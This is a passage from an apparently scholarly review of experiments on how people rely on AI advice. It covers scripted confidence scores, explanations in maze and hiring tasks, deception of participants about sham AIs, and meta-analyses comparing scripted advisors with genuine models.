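Here c is the confidence shown, v is the participant's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, b is her general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly she responds to the score. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the scores at face value. After each trial, b and w shift in proportion to the gap between her estimate and the outcome. In the overconfident group, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 over the session, and in the underconfident group it rose from 0.57 to 2.5. Participants with reversed scores needed a negative w. Those who learned the rule ended with an average w of −2.15. The others ended near zero, which means they had stopped using the score without discovering that they should invert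 it.

This is probably close to the best people can do, because the participants got feedback after every trial, had no answer of their own to defend and had nothing else to attend to. Many advice experiments give no feedback, so participants can compare the scores only with their own opinions.

### Five confident mistakes

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied how people respond when confidence scores that have been useful suddenly become misleading. Participants saw 60 questions with answers and confidence scores from a simulated AI. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgment and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises because participants in an earlier version of the experiment had looked up the answers to real questions.

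For the control group, the AI had a 70% chance of being right on each question. Its confidence score was a random number between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. A second group saw ten such questions, then five that the AI answered wrongly with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more like the first ten. For a third group, the AI instead answered those five questions correctly with 10% to 40% confidence.

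After the five confident mistakes, people bet about 5 cents per question, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 89%. From then on, they earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 4.2 cents for people shown the five unconfident right answers and 5.2 cents for the control group. In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number of confident mistakes. A single mistake had no statistically significant effect on bets. After five, bets were still lower than the control group's at the end of the session, although people's judgments had become nearly as accurate.

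At first this caution was reasonable. In the ten opening questions, participants saw, on average, between two and three answers with at least 70% confidence, all correct. They then saw five in a row that were wrong. By the end of the session they had seen about 12 more confident answers, all correct, so continuing to bet low was harder to justify, though they couldn't know that the mistakes were over.

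Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that confident mistakes damage trust more than unconfident right answers do. But the groups differed in the AI's accuracy as well as its confidence, since one saw five confident wrong answers and the other saw five unconfident right ones. People lose trust after errors even when the AI gives no confidence score. Adding a group that saw five wrong answers with low confidence would show how much of the damage came from the misplaced confidence.

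The ordinary questions weren't calibrated in the usual sense, though the paper calls them calibrated. The script made every answer with a score above 55% right and every answer with a score below 45% wrong, so an answer shown with a score of 60% was certain to be right. Similarly, in the standard script of Li and Steyvers, an AI showing 60% was right about 96% of the time.

The confidence scores in both scripts also separate correct from incorrect advice better than those of many real models. The correlation between score and correctness is about 0.75 in the betting game and 0.9 in the dot experiment. Rechkemmer and Yin trained four models to predict the outcomes of speed dates, and on the 40 cases they used, the correlation was 0.64 for a neural network and between 0.18 and 0.28 for the other three. People would take longer to learn what such weakly correlated scores mean, and a few misleading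 scores would be less noticeable.

### Scores that are too high or too low on average

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the simulated AI's average confidence score and kept its accuracy at 70%. The scores averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. The 126 participants decided whether each photograph came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and answered again. After ten practice photographs without feedback, they judged 30 more.

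| Average score | Switched to the advice when it was right | Switched to the advice when it was wrong | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 30% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 27% | 28% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 27% | 41% | 7.2 points |

The researchers report the first of these columns in reverse, as "disuse" rates of 73% to 83%. These rates apparently include photographs on which the participant had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch, so they probably don't mean that people rejected most of the correct advice. If the rates covered only disagreements, the advice could have raised the 70% group's accuracy by at most about 7 points, but it rose by 12.

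Low scores made people switch to correct advice less often without protecting them from wrong advice, while high scores made them follow wrong advice more often without increasing switches to correct advice. This is odd, because raising or lowering every score by the same amount should affect responses to right and wrong advice alike. One possible reason is that individual scores varied by up to 15 points around the average, and the three groups may have differed in which answers received the high scores. The researchers define calibration by the average alone, so an advisor that was most confident on its wrong answers would still count as well calibrated if its scores averaged 70%.

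Only 29% of participants with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognized it as such after the practice photographs. They could hardly have done better, because ten cases are too few to distinguish 70% accuracy from 80%, even with feedback.

In a second experiment with 126 new participants, the researchers told people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave feedback on each practice photograph and, at the end of practice, on the AI's overall accuracy. About three quarters of participants then identified the problem. With the overconfident AI, participants switched to wrong advice less often than in the first experiment (32% against 41%), but also to correct advice less often (20% against 27%). Accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not clearly more than the 7.2 points without the warning. People who learned that the scores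 were unreliable also lost trust in the answers, which were as accurate as before.

The speed-dating experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin found much weaker effects of confidence. Each of its 1,224 participants saw either low scores (50% to 80%) or high ones (80% to 100%) throughout. The scores came from the four trained models, and the researchers picked cases on which the compared models gave the same answers. Before getting feedback on the model's accuracy, participants who saw high scores thought its predictions were about 7 percentage points more likely to be right, at least when the model was performing poorly. But they didn't reliably switch to its answers more often, before or after the feedback.

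A likely reason for the difference is that Rechkemmer and Yin also told participants how accurate the model had been, whereas Li and colleagues gave no such figure in their first experiment. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat an accuracy figure as a fact and a confidence score as an estimate. If so, a scripted score has most influence when participants have no other information about the advisor's quality. This is the case in many experiments that withhold the accuracy figure to keep trust from varying.

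### The maze experiments

Participants can use a confidence score to decide how far to believe an answer, while an explanation may also give them something to check. By the early 2020s, several experiments had found that explanations didn't reduce over-reliance, and some researchers attributed this to mental shortcuts or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit. If checking takes as much effort as doing the task, they gain nothing by it, and many will accept the advice. An explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than solving the problem alone.

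To test this, the researchers needed a task whose difficulty they could vary without changing anything else. Participants saw a maze of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares and had to decide which of its four exits they could reach from the start. Someone guessing would pick the AI's wrong answer only a quarter of the time, which made over-reliance easier to distinguish from chance than in a two-option task.

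The researchers made the simulated AI right on exactly 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies, so that participants would have no general reason to prefer the AI's judgment or their own. They also divided the errors about equally among mazes with short, medium and long solutions so that participants wouldn't notice a pattern. Participants got feedback while practicing, first alone and then with the AI, but not during the test. The researchers never told them the AI's accuracy.

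In the basic explanation, the AI's route appeared as a highlighted line from the start to the exit it recommended. When the recommendation was wrong, the line passed through a wall. The researchers made other versions that were harder or easier to check:

- a written list of steps, such as "left, up, right", which participants had to trace through the maze
- a highlighted route that stopped where it crossed the wall
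- a highlighted route that turned blue after crossing the wall

In the first study, with 340 people, highlighting the route reduced over-reliance on the AI in large mazes but made no detectable difference in small or medium ones. Participants could solve a small maze almost at a glance, so the route saved them little work. In the second study, participants over-relied on the AI more in medium and large mazes when it gave written steps than when it highlighted the route. The written steps did not reduce over-reliance compared with giving no explanation.

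The third study, which the researchers describe as exploratory, tested the two easiest versions on large mazes. None of the 15 people who saw the blue route accepted any of their three wrong answers. Even if those 45 trials were independent, the true acceptance rate could be as high as about 8%. In the fourth study, 114 people earned either one cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and followed wrong advice less often when the reward was higher. A fifth study found that people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

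The results support the cost-benefit account, but the AI's accuracy matched people's only on average. After a preliminary test with six people, the researchers dropped any small maze that someone had failed to solve and any larger maze that everyone had solved. Unaided people must therefore have done better than the AI on small mazes and probably worse on large ones. Participants who followed the AI on a large maze without checking may have chosen sensibly, even ignoring the effort they saved.

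### Explanations of hiring advice

In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) used a task closer to office work. In five experiments, 1,403 students and human-resources employees reviewed two-page résumés for a job as head of quality management at a car company. The researchers wrote 16 résumés, half of which met all the selection criteria. Participants who received advice saw the result of a supposed prescreening, which was right for 12 résumés and wrong for four that a computer chose at random.

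Two experiments compared advice attributed to an AI with the same advice attributed to a colleague. The other three compared AI advice with and without an explanation. In two of these, the explanation was a heatmap that colored the words supposedly most important to the AI. In the third, it was a set of bars showing how fully the candidate met each criterion.

| Percentage of correct decisions | First heatmap experiment | Second heatmap experiment | Bar charts |
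|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 70.6 | 72.7 | 72.0 |
| Advice without explanation | 73.7 | 72.8 | 72.6 |
| Advice with explanation | 74.4 | 73.6 | 74.3 |
| All participants with advice, when it was right | 78.4 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| All participants with advice, when it was wrong | 61.1 | 62.1 | 63.0 |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by less than two percentage points in each experiment and didn't reduce the harm from wrong advice. In the first heatmap experiment, participants followed wrong advice 39% of the time. Unaided people made the wrong decision on 29% of the résumés, and the wrong advice fell on résumés at random, so the advice accounts for only about 10 of those 39 points.

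The cost-benefit account would predict this result. A heatmap shows a recruiter which words the AI supposedly relied on, but not what it concluded from them. A bar chart can direct her to a doubtful criterion, but she still has to find the evidence in the résumé, which is most of the work of judging the candidate. The explanations in the maze experiments worked because participants could find the mistake without solving the maze. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) found a similar result with real data sets in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* People could tell right predictions from wrong ones to some extent, but explanations didn't significantly improve this.

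### Whether a hand-written explanation gives the error away

Scripted explanations can make errors too easy to spot, because the person writing them knows which answers are wrong. In the maze experiments, this is true of some versions but not others. Any unbroken route to a wrong exit has to cross a wall, so a real maze-solving program that drew its route would expose its mistake in the same way. The blue route, however, marks the point where the route becomes illegal. A program that could identify that point could also have rejected the route, so only a script is likely to produce this explanation. The finding that over-reliance can fall to zero therefore comes from an explanation that few real systems could provide.

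When an AI's answer is wrong, most types of explanation, such as a heatmap or a paragraph of reasons, don't have to contain a visible flaw, so the researcher decides how obvious the mistake is. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* summarizes three experiments that made it fairly obvious. Morrison and colleagues had people identify birds with help from an AI, and deliberately wrote some explanations that didn't match the picture. Spitzer and colleagues did something similar with styles of architecture, and Cabitza and colleagues with logic puzzles. Wrong explanations lowered people's performance in all three experiments, and in the bird experiment they harmed non-experts most. In the architecture experiment, people also did worse when they later worked alone.

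These results suggest that people don't automatically become suspicious when an explanation is inconsistent. A beginner who can't tell one warbler from another won't notice that the explanation describes the wrong wing, and may learn something false from it. An expert will notice, and may also infer that the answer is wrong. If a real system's explanation would have been less obviously wrong, a hand-written flaw therefore exaggerates how well people catch errors, more so for experts than for beginners.

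Scripted explanations may also hide errors better than real ones because they are usually tidier. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that real explanation methods can list features that had no effect on the decision, or give different explanations for the same model and data. But messy explanations help people catch errors only if they accompany wrong answers more often than right ones. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) included two low-quality explanations in a bird-identification task to make the set more realistic. One accompanied a right answer and the other a wrong answer, so explanation quality did not reveal which answers were wrong.

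An explanation can be judged like a confidence score, by how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Genuine explanations contain some clues to whether an answer is right, but people often use the wrong clues. In the question-answering games in *AI, Take the Wheel*, which used real AI systems, the features of explanations that predicted a correct answer differed from those people trusted. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

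If a researcher writes short, hesitant explanations for wrong answers and full, assured ones for right answers, length and tone become better clues to whether an answer is right than they would be with a real model. People already rely on these clues, so participants will catch more errors than they would in practice. A researcher can also make the opposite mistake by putting extra effort into making the wrong answers persuasive. I expect the first mistake to be more common, because it is hard to write a detailed argument for something one knows to be false.

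Explanations can also have little effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or neither. Their confidence in their own decisions was almost the same in all three groups (5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale). Participants were more confident when the AI expressed high certainty than when it expressed low certainty. By contrast, explanations from a language model helped people reject wrong answers on the law-school questions that Cohen and colleagues used, perhaps because readers could compare each step of the argument with the text of the question.

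Before running the main experiment, researchers can measure how easily people spot wrong answers from the scripted explanations alone. They can show a separate group the explanations without the cases and ask which answers are wrong, then do the same with a real model's explanations for its own right and wrong answers. If people identify 80% of the scripted errors and 55% of the real ones, with equally few false alarms, the scripted errors are too easy to spot. Having one language model write the explanations for both right and wrong answers, at the same length and in the same tone, would remove many accidental clues while keeping any flaws that are unavoidable when arguing for a wrong answer.

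## Whether participants believe the advice comes from an AI

Every experiment with a scripted advisor depends on participants treating the script as they would a real system. Collins points out that this requires participants to believe the advice comes from an AI, and the substitute to produce the same behavior as a real system would. Researchers rarely test either condition.

A participant who suspects that a person wrote the advice may start trying to work out the deception instead of judging the case. Advice can raise suspicion if it doesn't seem computer-generated, for example if the phrasing changes oddly from case to case. Participants can also believe that the advice comes from an AI but imagine the wrong kind of AI. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day may expect an AI to give reasons and answer questions, and may assume that a label shown without explanation comes from an outdated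 program.

Suspicion distorts the results more when more participants have doubts. Suppose participants follow 40% of wrong advice on average, but those who doubt the AI is real follow only 25%. If 16% of participants have doubts, the rest must follow about 43%, so the average is nearly right. If 58% have doubts, the rest must follow about 61%, and the average badly understates how much people over-rely on an AI they believe is real.

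### A robotic voice on moral dilemmas

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), 165 participants judged 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. One group answered alone, and another joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same prearranged answers. The researchers told the other two groups that they were hearing from an autonomous AI that was analyzing the dilemmas, but a hidden assistant was playing prerecorded messages in a synthesized, robotic voice. One of these two groups heard only the answers, and the other also heard a sentence or two of justification. On 12 of the dilemmas, the recorded answer was one that most people would find morally wrong.

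An ethics committee approved the study, participants signed consent forms, and the researchers told them afterwards that the AI had been simulated. The researchers report that the AI with justifications influenced people about as much as the human group did, and more than the AI without justifications. Their measure of conformity is hard to interpret, though, because it is a distance from answers derived from the control group, and they treat a smaller distance as more conformity.

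The researchers don't report asking participants whether they believed the AI was real, but they interviewed 20 people from each experimental group about how they saw it. The published excerpts suggest that people believed it was real. One participant who had heard only answers, without justifications, said the model "has not been fully trained yet", and another called it a soulless machine. People who had heard justifications described a system with built-in moral norms.

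The two groups therefore seem to have imagined AIs of different quality. The content of the justifications may have persuaded people, or the justifications may have made the voice sound more like the AI systems people now use. Adding a group that heard fluent but irrelevant comments would help separate these explanations.

### Asking participants whether they believed it

The 16% and 58% in the calculation above come from an experiment by Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), reported in *AI enhances our performance*. Sixty-four people identified letters that flashed on a screen, while an AI supposedly adjusted the pace to their stress, measured by electrodes on their fingers. After revealing that there was no AI, the researchers asked participants whether they had believed in it. Twenty-seven said yes, 27 said partially and 10 said no. The share of doubters is therefore 16%, or 58% if it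 includes those who partially believed.

Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, found that none of the 28 students who tested a supposedly AI-assisted computer mouse doubted that it used AI. To make the deception convincing, the researchers faked a small setup error while the mouse "connected" to its AI, and in one condition they had participants take off their watches and rest a hand on a dummy sensor. With only 28 participants, the true share of doubters could still be as high as about 12%.

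The two teams also asked participants about their doubts at different times. Von Felten and colleagues asked before the debriefing, which probably undercounts doubters because voicing a suspicion meant accusing the researchers of lying. Blackhart, Brown and colleagues (2012) found in *Assessing the Adequacy of Postexperimental Inquiries in Deception Research* that participants are often unwilling to admit suspicion, and that offering a reward and asking by computer helped only modestly. Kloft and colleagues asked after the reveal, which may overcount doubters because it is then easy to claim that one had doubts all along.

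Some participants suspect deception even when researchers are honest. In *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser (2022) told some crowd workers the true purpose of a coin-flipping study and others a false one. About 17% suspected deception of some kind, and the rate didn't differ between the groups. Some participants would presumably doubt a genuine AI model too, so the useful figure is how many more doubt a scripted advisor.

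Excluding participants who doubt that the advice comes from an AI can make the results more biased. Suppose 20 of 100 participants catch most of the advisor's errors, follow only 10% of its wrong advice, and conclude from the errors that the AI is fake. The other 80 follow 45% of the wrong advice. Over-reliance is 38% for the whole sample but 45% without the doubters, because the exclusion removes the participants who were best at spotting errors. Reporting the results with and without them is safer.

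Some studies exclude participants who don't understand the description of the system, whether or not they believe it. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) dropped 75 of the 349 people who completed their first experiment because they couldn't correctly answer questions about the system's description. Participants who pass such a quiz have read the description, but they may still think it is untrue.

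### What a sham AI changes

These sham-AI experiments work like medical placebo trials. The supposed AI does nothing, so any change in results must come from what people believe about it. Kosch and colleagues gave everyone similar word puzzles, with no adaptive difficulty. They told one group that the difficulty would adapt to errors, another that an AI would adapt it by reading their heart rate and emotions through a webcam, and a third that it would not adapt.

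People who expected the puzzles to adapt to their errors thought they would do better than those who expected no adaptation. The webcam story had no clear effect on expectations in this experiment. In a second experiment, 100 people worked both with and without the supposed webcam AI and rated their own performance higher with it. Error rates didn't detectably change in either experiment.

Von Felten and colleagues also found that students expected to do better with AI but didn't. On a seven-point scale, students expected a performance of 3.6 with the ordinary mouse and about 5.6 with either AI version, but their speed and accuracy stayed the same. Kloft and colleagues found a small effect on performance. People responded in 604 milliseconds on average and got 90.1% of the letters right when they thought the AI was on, compared with 611 milliseconds and 89.4% when they thought it was off.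 Practice made them 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first. The effect of the sham AI didn't vary with how much people said they had believed in it, but ten disbelievers are too few to reveal a modest difference.

Researchers may also have trouble lowering people's expectations. Kloft and colleagues told half of their participants that the system had worsened performance and increased stress in earlier users, yet these participants still expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up, some participants had to show that they understood the negative description before continuing. They no longer expected more correct answers with the AI, but they still expected to be faster. Calling a scripted advisor unreliable may therefore have less effect than researchers intend.

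The lack of a clear effect on performance is only weak reassurance for advice experiments. Believing that an AI is involved can directly change whether someone accepts a recommendation, even though it can do little to change how fast they move a mouse.

### The same advice under two labels

To measure that influence, researchers can give everyone identical advice and vary who it supposedly comes from. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues did this in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2022) with four tasks: dating paintings, recognizing cities, guessing incomes from census data and spotting sarcasm in online posts. They based the advice on the average answers of about 50 people, with some random adjustments. Participants read that it came from either an AI or a human and that the source was 80% accurate.

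| Task | Share who thought this source was better | Label that made people revise more often |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 67% AI | AI |
| Cities | 62% AI | AI |
| Incomes | 66% AI | AI |
| Sarcasm | 80% human | Human |

The source label mainly affected whether people changed their answers at all. Those who did moved about as far toward the advice with either label. Results were similar when dermatologists decided whether to biopsy a skin lesion.

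If participants' opinions of AI on a given task determine how often they use the advice, an experiment with scripted advice measures their reliance on the AI they imagine. Those opinions change over time. Someone who doubted in 2022 that a machine could detect sarcasm may think differently after years of using chatbots, and may respond differently to the same script. An old experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much labeling advice as AI affects participants today.

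Calling an advisor "AI" can also change people's opinion of it without changing how much they follow its advice. Von Felten and colleagues cite an experiment by Leffrang and Mueller that found this for a standard statistical model. In that experiment, measuring trust only by questionnaire would have overstated the label's importance.

### An average presented as an algorithm

Vodrahalli and colleagues falsely attributed human answers to an AI. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) also gave everyone the same advice, but tried to describe its source truthfully. The advice was the average of earlier participants' estimates. They argued that they could truthfully attribute it to either people or an algorithm, because averaging is a simple algorithm.

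In their first experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a 164-pound man from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. Half read that the figure was the average estimate of past participants. The others read that "an algorithm ran calculations based on estimates of participants from a past study." People moved 45% of the way toward the advice when told it came from an algorithm and 30% when told it came from people. The gap was similar when people forecast the chart positions of songs (37% for the algorithm against 21% for people) and when they predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable to be around one stranger would find another (38% against 26%).

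Collins doesn't accept that this avoids deception, because the word "algorithm" leads people to expect more than an average. His objection is strongest for the attraction task, where participants read only that an algorithm had estimated a person's attractiveness from someone else's perspective. He says he would now assume a model had analyzed the text, and he wonders what participants imagined in 2019, before such models were familiar. The same description would still be true today, but participants would probably take it to mean something different.

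Logg and colleagues have some supporting evidence. When they asked 226 people to define an algorithm, 42% described mathematics, an equation or a calculation, and another 26% a step-by-step procedure. An average fits both descriptions. But a participant can know what the word means without knowing what information this particular algorithm used or how sophisticated it was.

The weight experiment provides better evidence that a mistaken idea of the algorithm's inputs does not explain the whole effect, because participants were told that the algorithm had worked from other people's estimates. The effect was still 15 percentage points, about the same as in the song and attraction tasks (16 and 12 points), where the wording revealed less. However, the tasks differed in other ways, and "ran calculations" may still suggest something more sophisticated than averaging.

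In a later experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told participants more about where the advice came from. They described the algorithm as based on 314 people's estimates, and the human advice as the estimate of one person chosen at random from those 314. Participants moved their estimates 34% of the way toward the algorithm's advice and 24% of the way toward the person's. This doesn't settle the dispute, because an average of 314 estimates deserves more weight than a single guess, whether or not it is called an algorithm. A cleaner test would describe the advice to everyone as the average of 314 estimates and add the word "algorithm" for half of the participants.

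The first experiments show that the word increased people's use of the advice, but they are weaker evidence of how people treat the more sophisticated systems the word may have brought to mind. Even when researchers describe the source of the advice truthfully, they may not know what participants believed about it.

### The dispute over deception

Experimental economists in effect ban false statements to participants. Journals enforce the ban by rejecting experiments that break it, sometimes under an explicit policy. Economists generally distinguish lying from leaving things out, so a researcher may keep the hypothesis secret but may not tell participants that made-up advice comes from an AI. Showing a real model's stored answers would usually be allowed, provided the researcher says nothing false about how they were chosen.

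One reason for the ban is that suspicion changes behavior. In conformity experiments, which test whether people go along with a group's wrong answers, participants who suspected deception conformed less. Following an AI's wrong advice is similar enough that suspicion would probably reduce it too. The other reason is that researchers share participants. Someone who learns in a debriefing that her partner or advisor was invented may distrust the next experimenter, even if that experimenter is telling the truth.

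Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), in *To deceive or not to deceive*, tested this by deceiving some of their participants. In a laboratory at Berkeley, 261 people played an investment game. About half of them thought they were playing with another person but were playing with a computer, and they learned the truth at the end. A few weeks later, a different researcher invited everyone back.

Of the participants who had been deceived, 51% returned, compared with 58% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Deceived women returned much less often than other women (43% against 66%), while deceived men returned somewhat more often than other men. Among those who returned, 14% of the deceived and 3% of the others made inconsistent choices between gambles, perhaps because the deceived participants took the task less seriously. The groups showed no clear overall difference in generosity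 or cooperation. Jamison and colleagues saw these results as "qualified support" for the ban on deception. According to Rahwan and colleagues, a replication that lost far fewer participants between sessions found no differences in behavior.

Rahwan and colleagues found little harm in experiments with more than 2,000 crowd workers. Lying to participants about a study's purpose didn't affect how honestly they reported coin flips and die rolls, even when the researchers tried to provoke suspicion by claiming to study "Juggling Clowns". People who had been deceived in the past were more suspicious but no less honest. In the second study, only 11% said they had never experienced deception in research, so on such platforms, deception may already have spoiled the shared pool of participants that economists want to protect.

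None of these experiments tested a fake AI. Inventing an advisor is more like inventing a partner, as Jamison and colleagues did, than like lying about a study's purpose, and deciding whether to report a coin flip honestly is different from deciding whether to trust a recommendation. Some older experiments found that deception affected later behavior only when the second task resembled the first, although Rahwan and colleagues conclude that more of the evidence points to no such effect. If resemblance matters, fake AIs will mostly harm other experiments on AI advice, including those that use real models.

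Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers permit deception under ethical review and normally debrief participants. Kosch and colleagues, for instance, revealed the deception and let people withdraw their data. Debriefing also teaches participants that an AI in an experiment may be fake. The Berkeley laboratory limits this problem by keeping two lists of participants and moving anyone who has been deceived off the list reserved for experiments without deception. Researchers who recruit from a large online marketplace can't easily keep such lists for one another.

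Psychology's written standards on deception are stricter than its practice suggests. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* explains that current ethics codes allow deception only in studies of fundamental importance that cannot avoid it. A script that imitates a dangerous failure of a medical system might qualify. A fake hotel-review classifier seems less likely to, because researchers could replay the answers of a real one.

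### Collins's critique and a way to test belief

Collins brings these objections together in a May 2026 essay. Researchers who invent an AI need participants to believe that the advice comes from it, but the advice itself may contradict that claim, and frequent debriefings on shared platforms may make participants less likely to believe it each year. These problems are harder to excuse if, as he argues, language models have removed much of the technical need for a fake AI.

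He admits that he has no firm view on some of the deception beyond a general wish to avoid it, and that he doesn't know how repeated debriefings affect participants. He also concedes that researchers have less control when they use genuine models, and he says that few of the ChatGPT experiments he has seen are useful for understanding how people interact with AI, or are still current when they appear. His essay therefore makes a good case for checking whether participants believe the script, but it doesn't show that replacing the script with a chatbot would produce a better experiment.

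Scripts go out of date as people get used to newer systems, so one from 2019 might need new wording to be as believable today. Researchers could have a language model write the text, which would make it look more like AI output and let them truthfully say that an AI wrote it. They would still be misleading participants if they presented errors they had assigned as the model's own judgment.

The most direct way to test whether belief matters is to tell some participants the truth. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* describes studies in which some people knew that the other players in a game were fictitious and others learned it only afterwards. In an advice experiment, researchers could randomly tell half of the participants that people wrote the recommendations to imitate an AI of a certain accuracy, and tell the other half that the recommendations came from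 an AI with that accuracy. If the two halves followed right advice at the same rate, and wrong advice at the same rate, the deception would be unnecessary for that task. Otherwise, the difference would give only a rough idea of how much disbelief could distort the results, because people who have agreed to play along with a simulation may behave differently from people who suspect they are being fooled.

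## How findings compare with studies of genuine models

The doubts about realism and belief would matter much less if people treated scripted advice the same way they treat advice from a genuine model. Researchers have run enough experiments of both kinds to compare the results, but only loosely, because the experiments also differ in their tasks, their participants and how often the advice is wrong.

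### Pooled results by type of AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. It used a scheme from Lai and colleagues to sort the AIs into deep learning models, "shallow" models such as linear regressions and small decision trees, and scripted "Wizard of Oz" advisors.

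The experiments measured performance in different units, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores being compared, s is the standard deviation of individual scores, and J is a correction that matters only in small samples. If people average 66% with an AI and 60% without it, and their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, g is about 0.6. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

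| Type of AI | Results | People with AI against people alone | People with AI against the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 65 | 0.82 (0.56 to 1.09) | −0.15 (−0.64 to 0.35) |
| Deep learning | 198 | 0.60 (0.45 to 0.75) | −0.02 (−0.27 to 0.24) |
| Shallow | 107 | 0.58 (0.42 to 0.75) | −0.59 (−0.85 to −0.33) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Scripted advisors seem to have helped people slightly more than genuine models did, but chance could explain the difference. The results in the last column are even less conclusive. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the true gap anywhere from −0.7 to 0.4 between scripted advisors and deep models, and from −0.1 to 1.0 between scripted advisors and shallow models, so scripted advisors could resemble either kind. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the type of AI mattered in this comparison (p = 0.026), but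 that mostly reflects the difference between deep and shallow models.

The interval for scripted advisors is wide partly because some experiments contributed several of the 65 results, and partly because results in this field vary widely. Across the collection, the standard deviation of the true effects is about 1.1, several times the gap between scripted advisors and deep models.

Much of that variation depends on whether people or the AI are better at the task. The average in the last column was −0.54 when the AI alone did better than people alone, and 0.46 when people did better. Experiments in which the AI was ahead 61% of the time would average about −0.15, the figure for scripted advisors. Experiments in which it was ahead 48% of the time would average about −0.02, the figure for deep models. A modest difference in how often the AI was ahead could therefore produce the whole gap, even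 if people treated both kinds of advice identically.

When researchers set a simulated advisor's accuracy, they also decide whether it is more accurate than the participants. Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed each factor separately, so their figures for each type of AI don't correct for the relative skill of humans and AI or for the task. Results from tasks with numerical data averaged −1.08, compared with 0.07 for images. Researchers often use shallow models for tables of numbers and deep networks for images, which may be why shallow models look so poor.

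The categories also group advice by what produced it, regardless of who chose the error rate, so a neural network's answers replayed on selected cases presumably count as deep learning.

### The same pattern without scripts

In October 2026, the same researchers published a second meta-analysis, covering only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the statistics. They excluded Wizard of Oz experiments and studies of simple predictive models, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers.

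People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, compared with 0.64 for all types of AI in the 2024 analysis). They again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35, compared with −0.23). The −0.35 estimate comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most researchers hadn't measured the AI by itself. It shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments, but remains statistically significant.

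Scripted advisors evidently aren't needed to produce this pattern. That was already likely, since they supplied only 18% of the results in the first analysis. But comparing the two analyses mostly means comparing older genuine models with newer ones, so their similarity is weak evidence about whether scripts measure reliance correctly.

Final performance is also a poor guide to reliance. Suppose people are right 60% of the time alone on two-option questions, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two participants keep every answer that the AI confirms, but handle disagreements differently:

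- The first adopts right advice in 34% of the disagreements where she was wrong, and gives up a right answer in 20% of those where the AI was wrong.
- The second adopts right advice 60% of the time and gives up a right answer 89% of the time.

Both participants answer about 68.5% of the questions correctly, which fits the pattern in the meta-analyses because it falls between their unaided score and the AI's. Yet the first seldom follows wrong advice, while the second almost always does. An experiment with scripted advice could therefore match the performance found with genuine models and still give a badly wrong estimate of over-reliance.

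### How people settle disagreements with genuine models

*Beyond AI advice* pooled ten datasets with genuine models, covering more than 41,000 judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrests. The models' accuracy ranged from 52% to 87%. On average, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong.

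In the population quiz whose scripted AI always contradicted the participant, people who saw the plain wording adopted right advice 26% of the time and kept right answers 76% of the time. With the warmer wording, the rates were 39% and 68%. The rates differed about as much between the two wordings as between the script and the average genuine model. However, the script's participants were worse at telling good advice from bad than participants in studies of genuine models. With the plain wording, they switched to wrong answers almost as often as to right ones, probably because a bare recommendation about two countries' populations gave them nothing to check.

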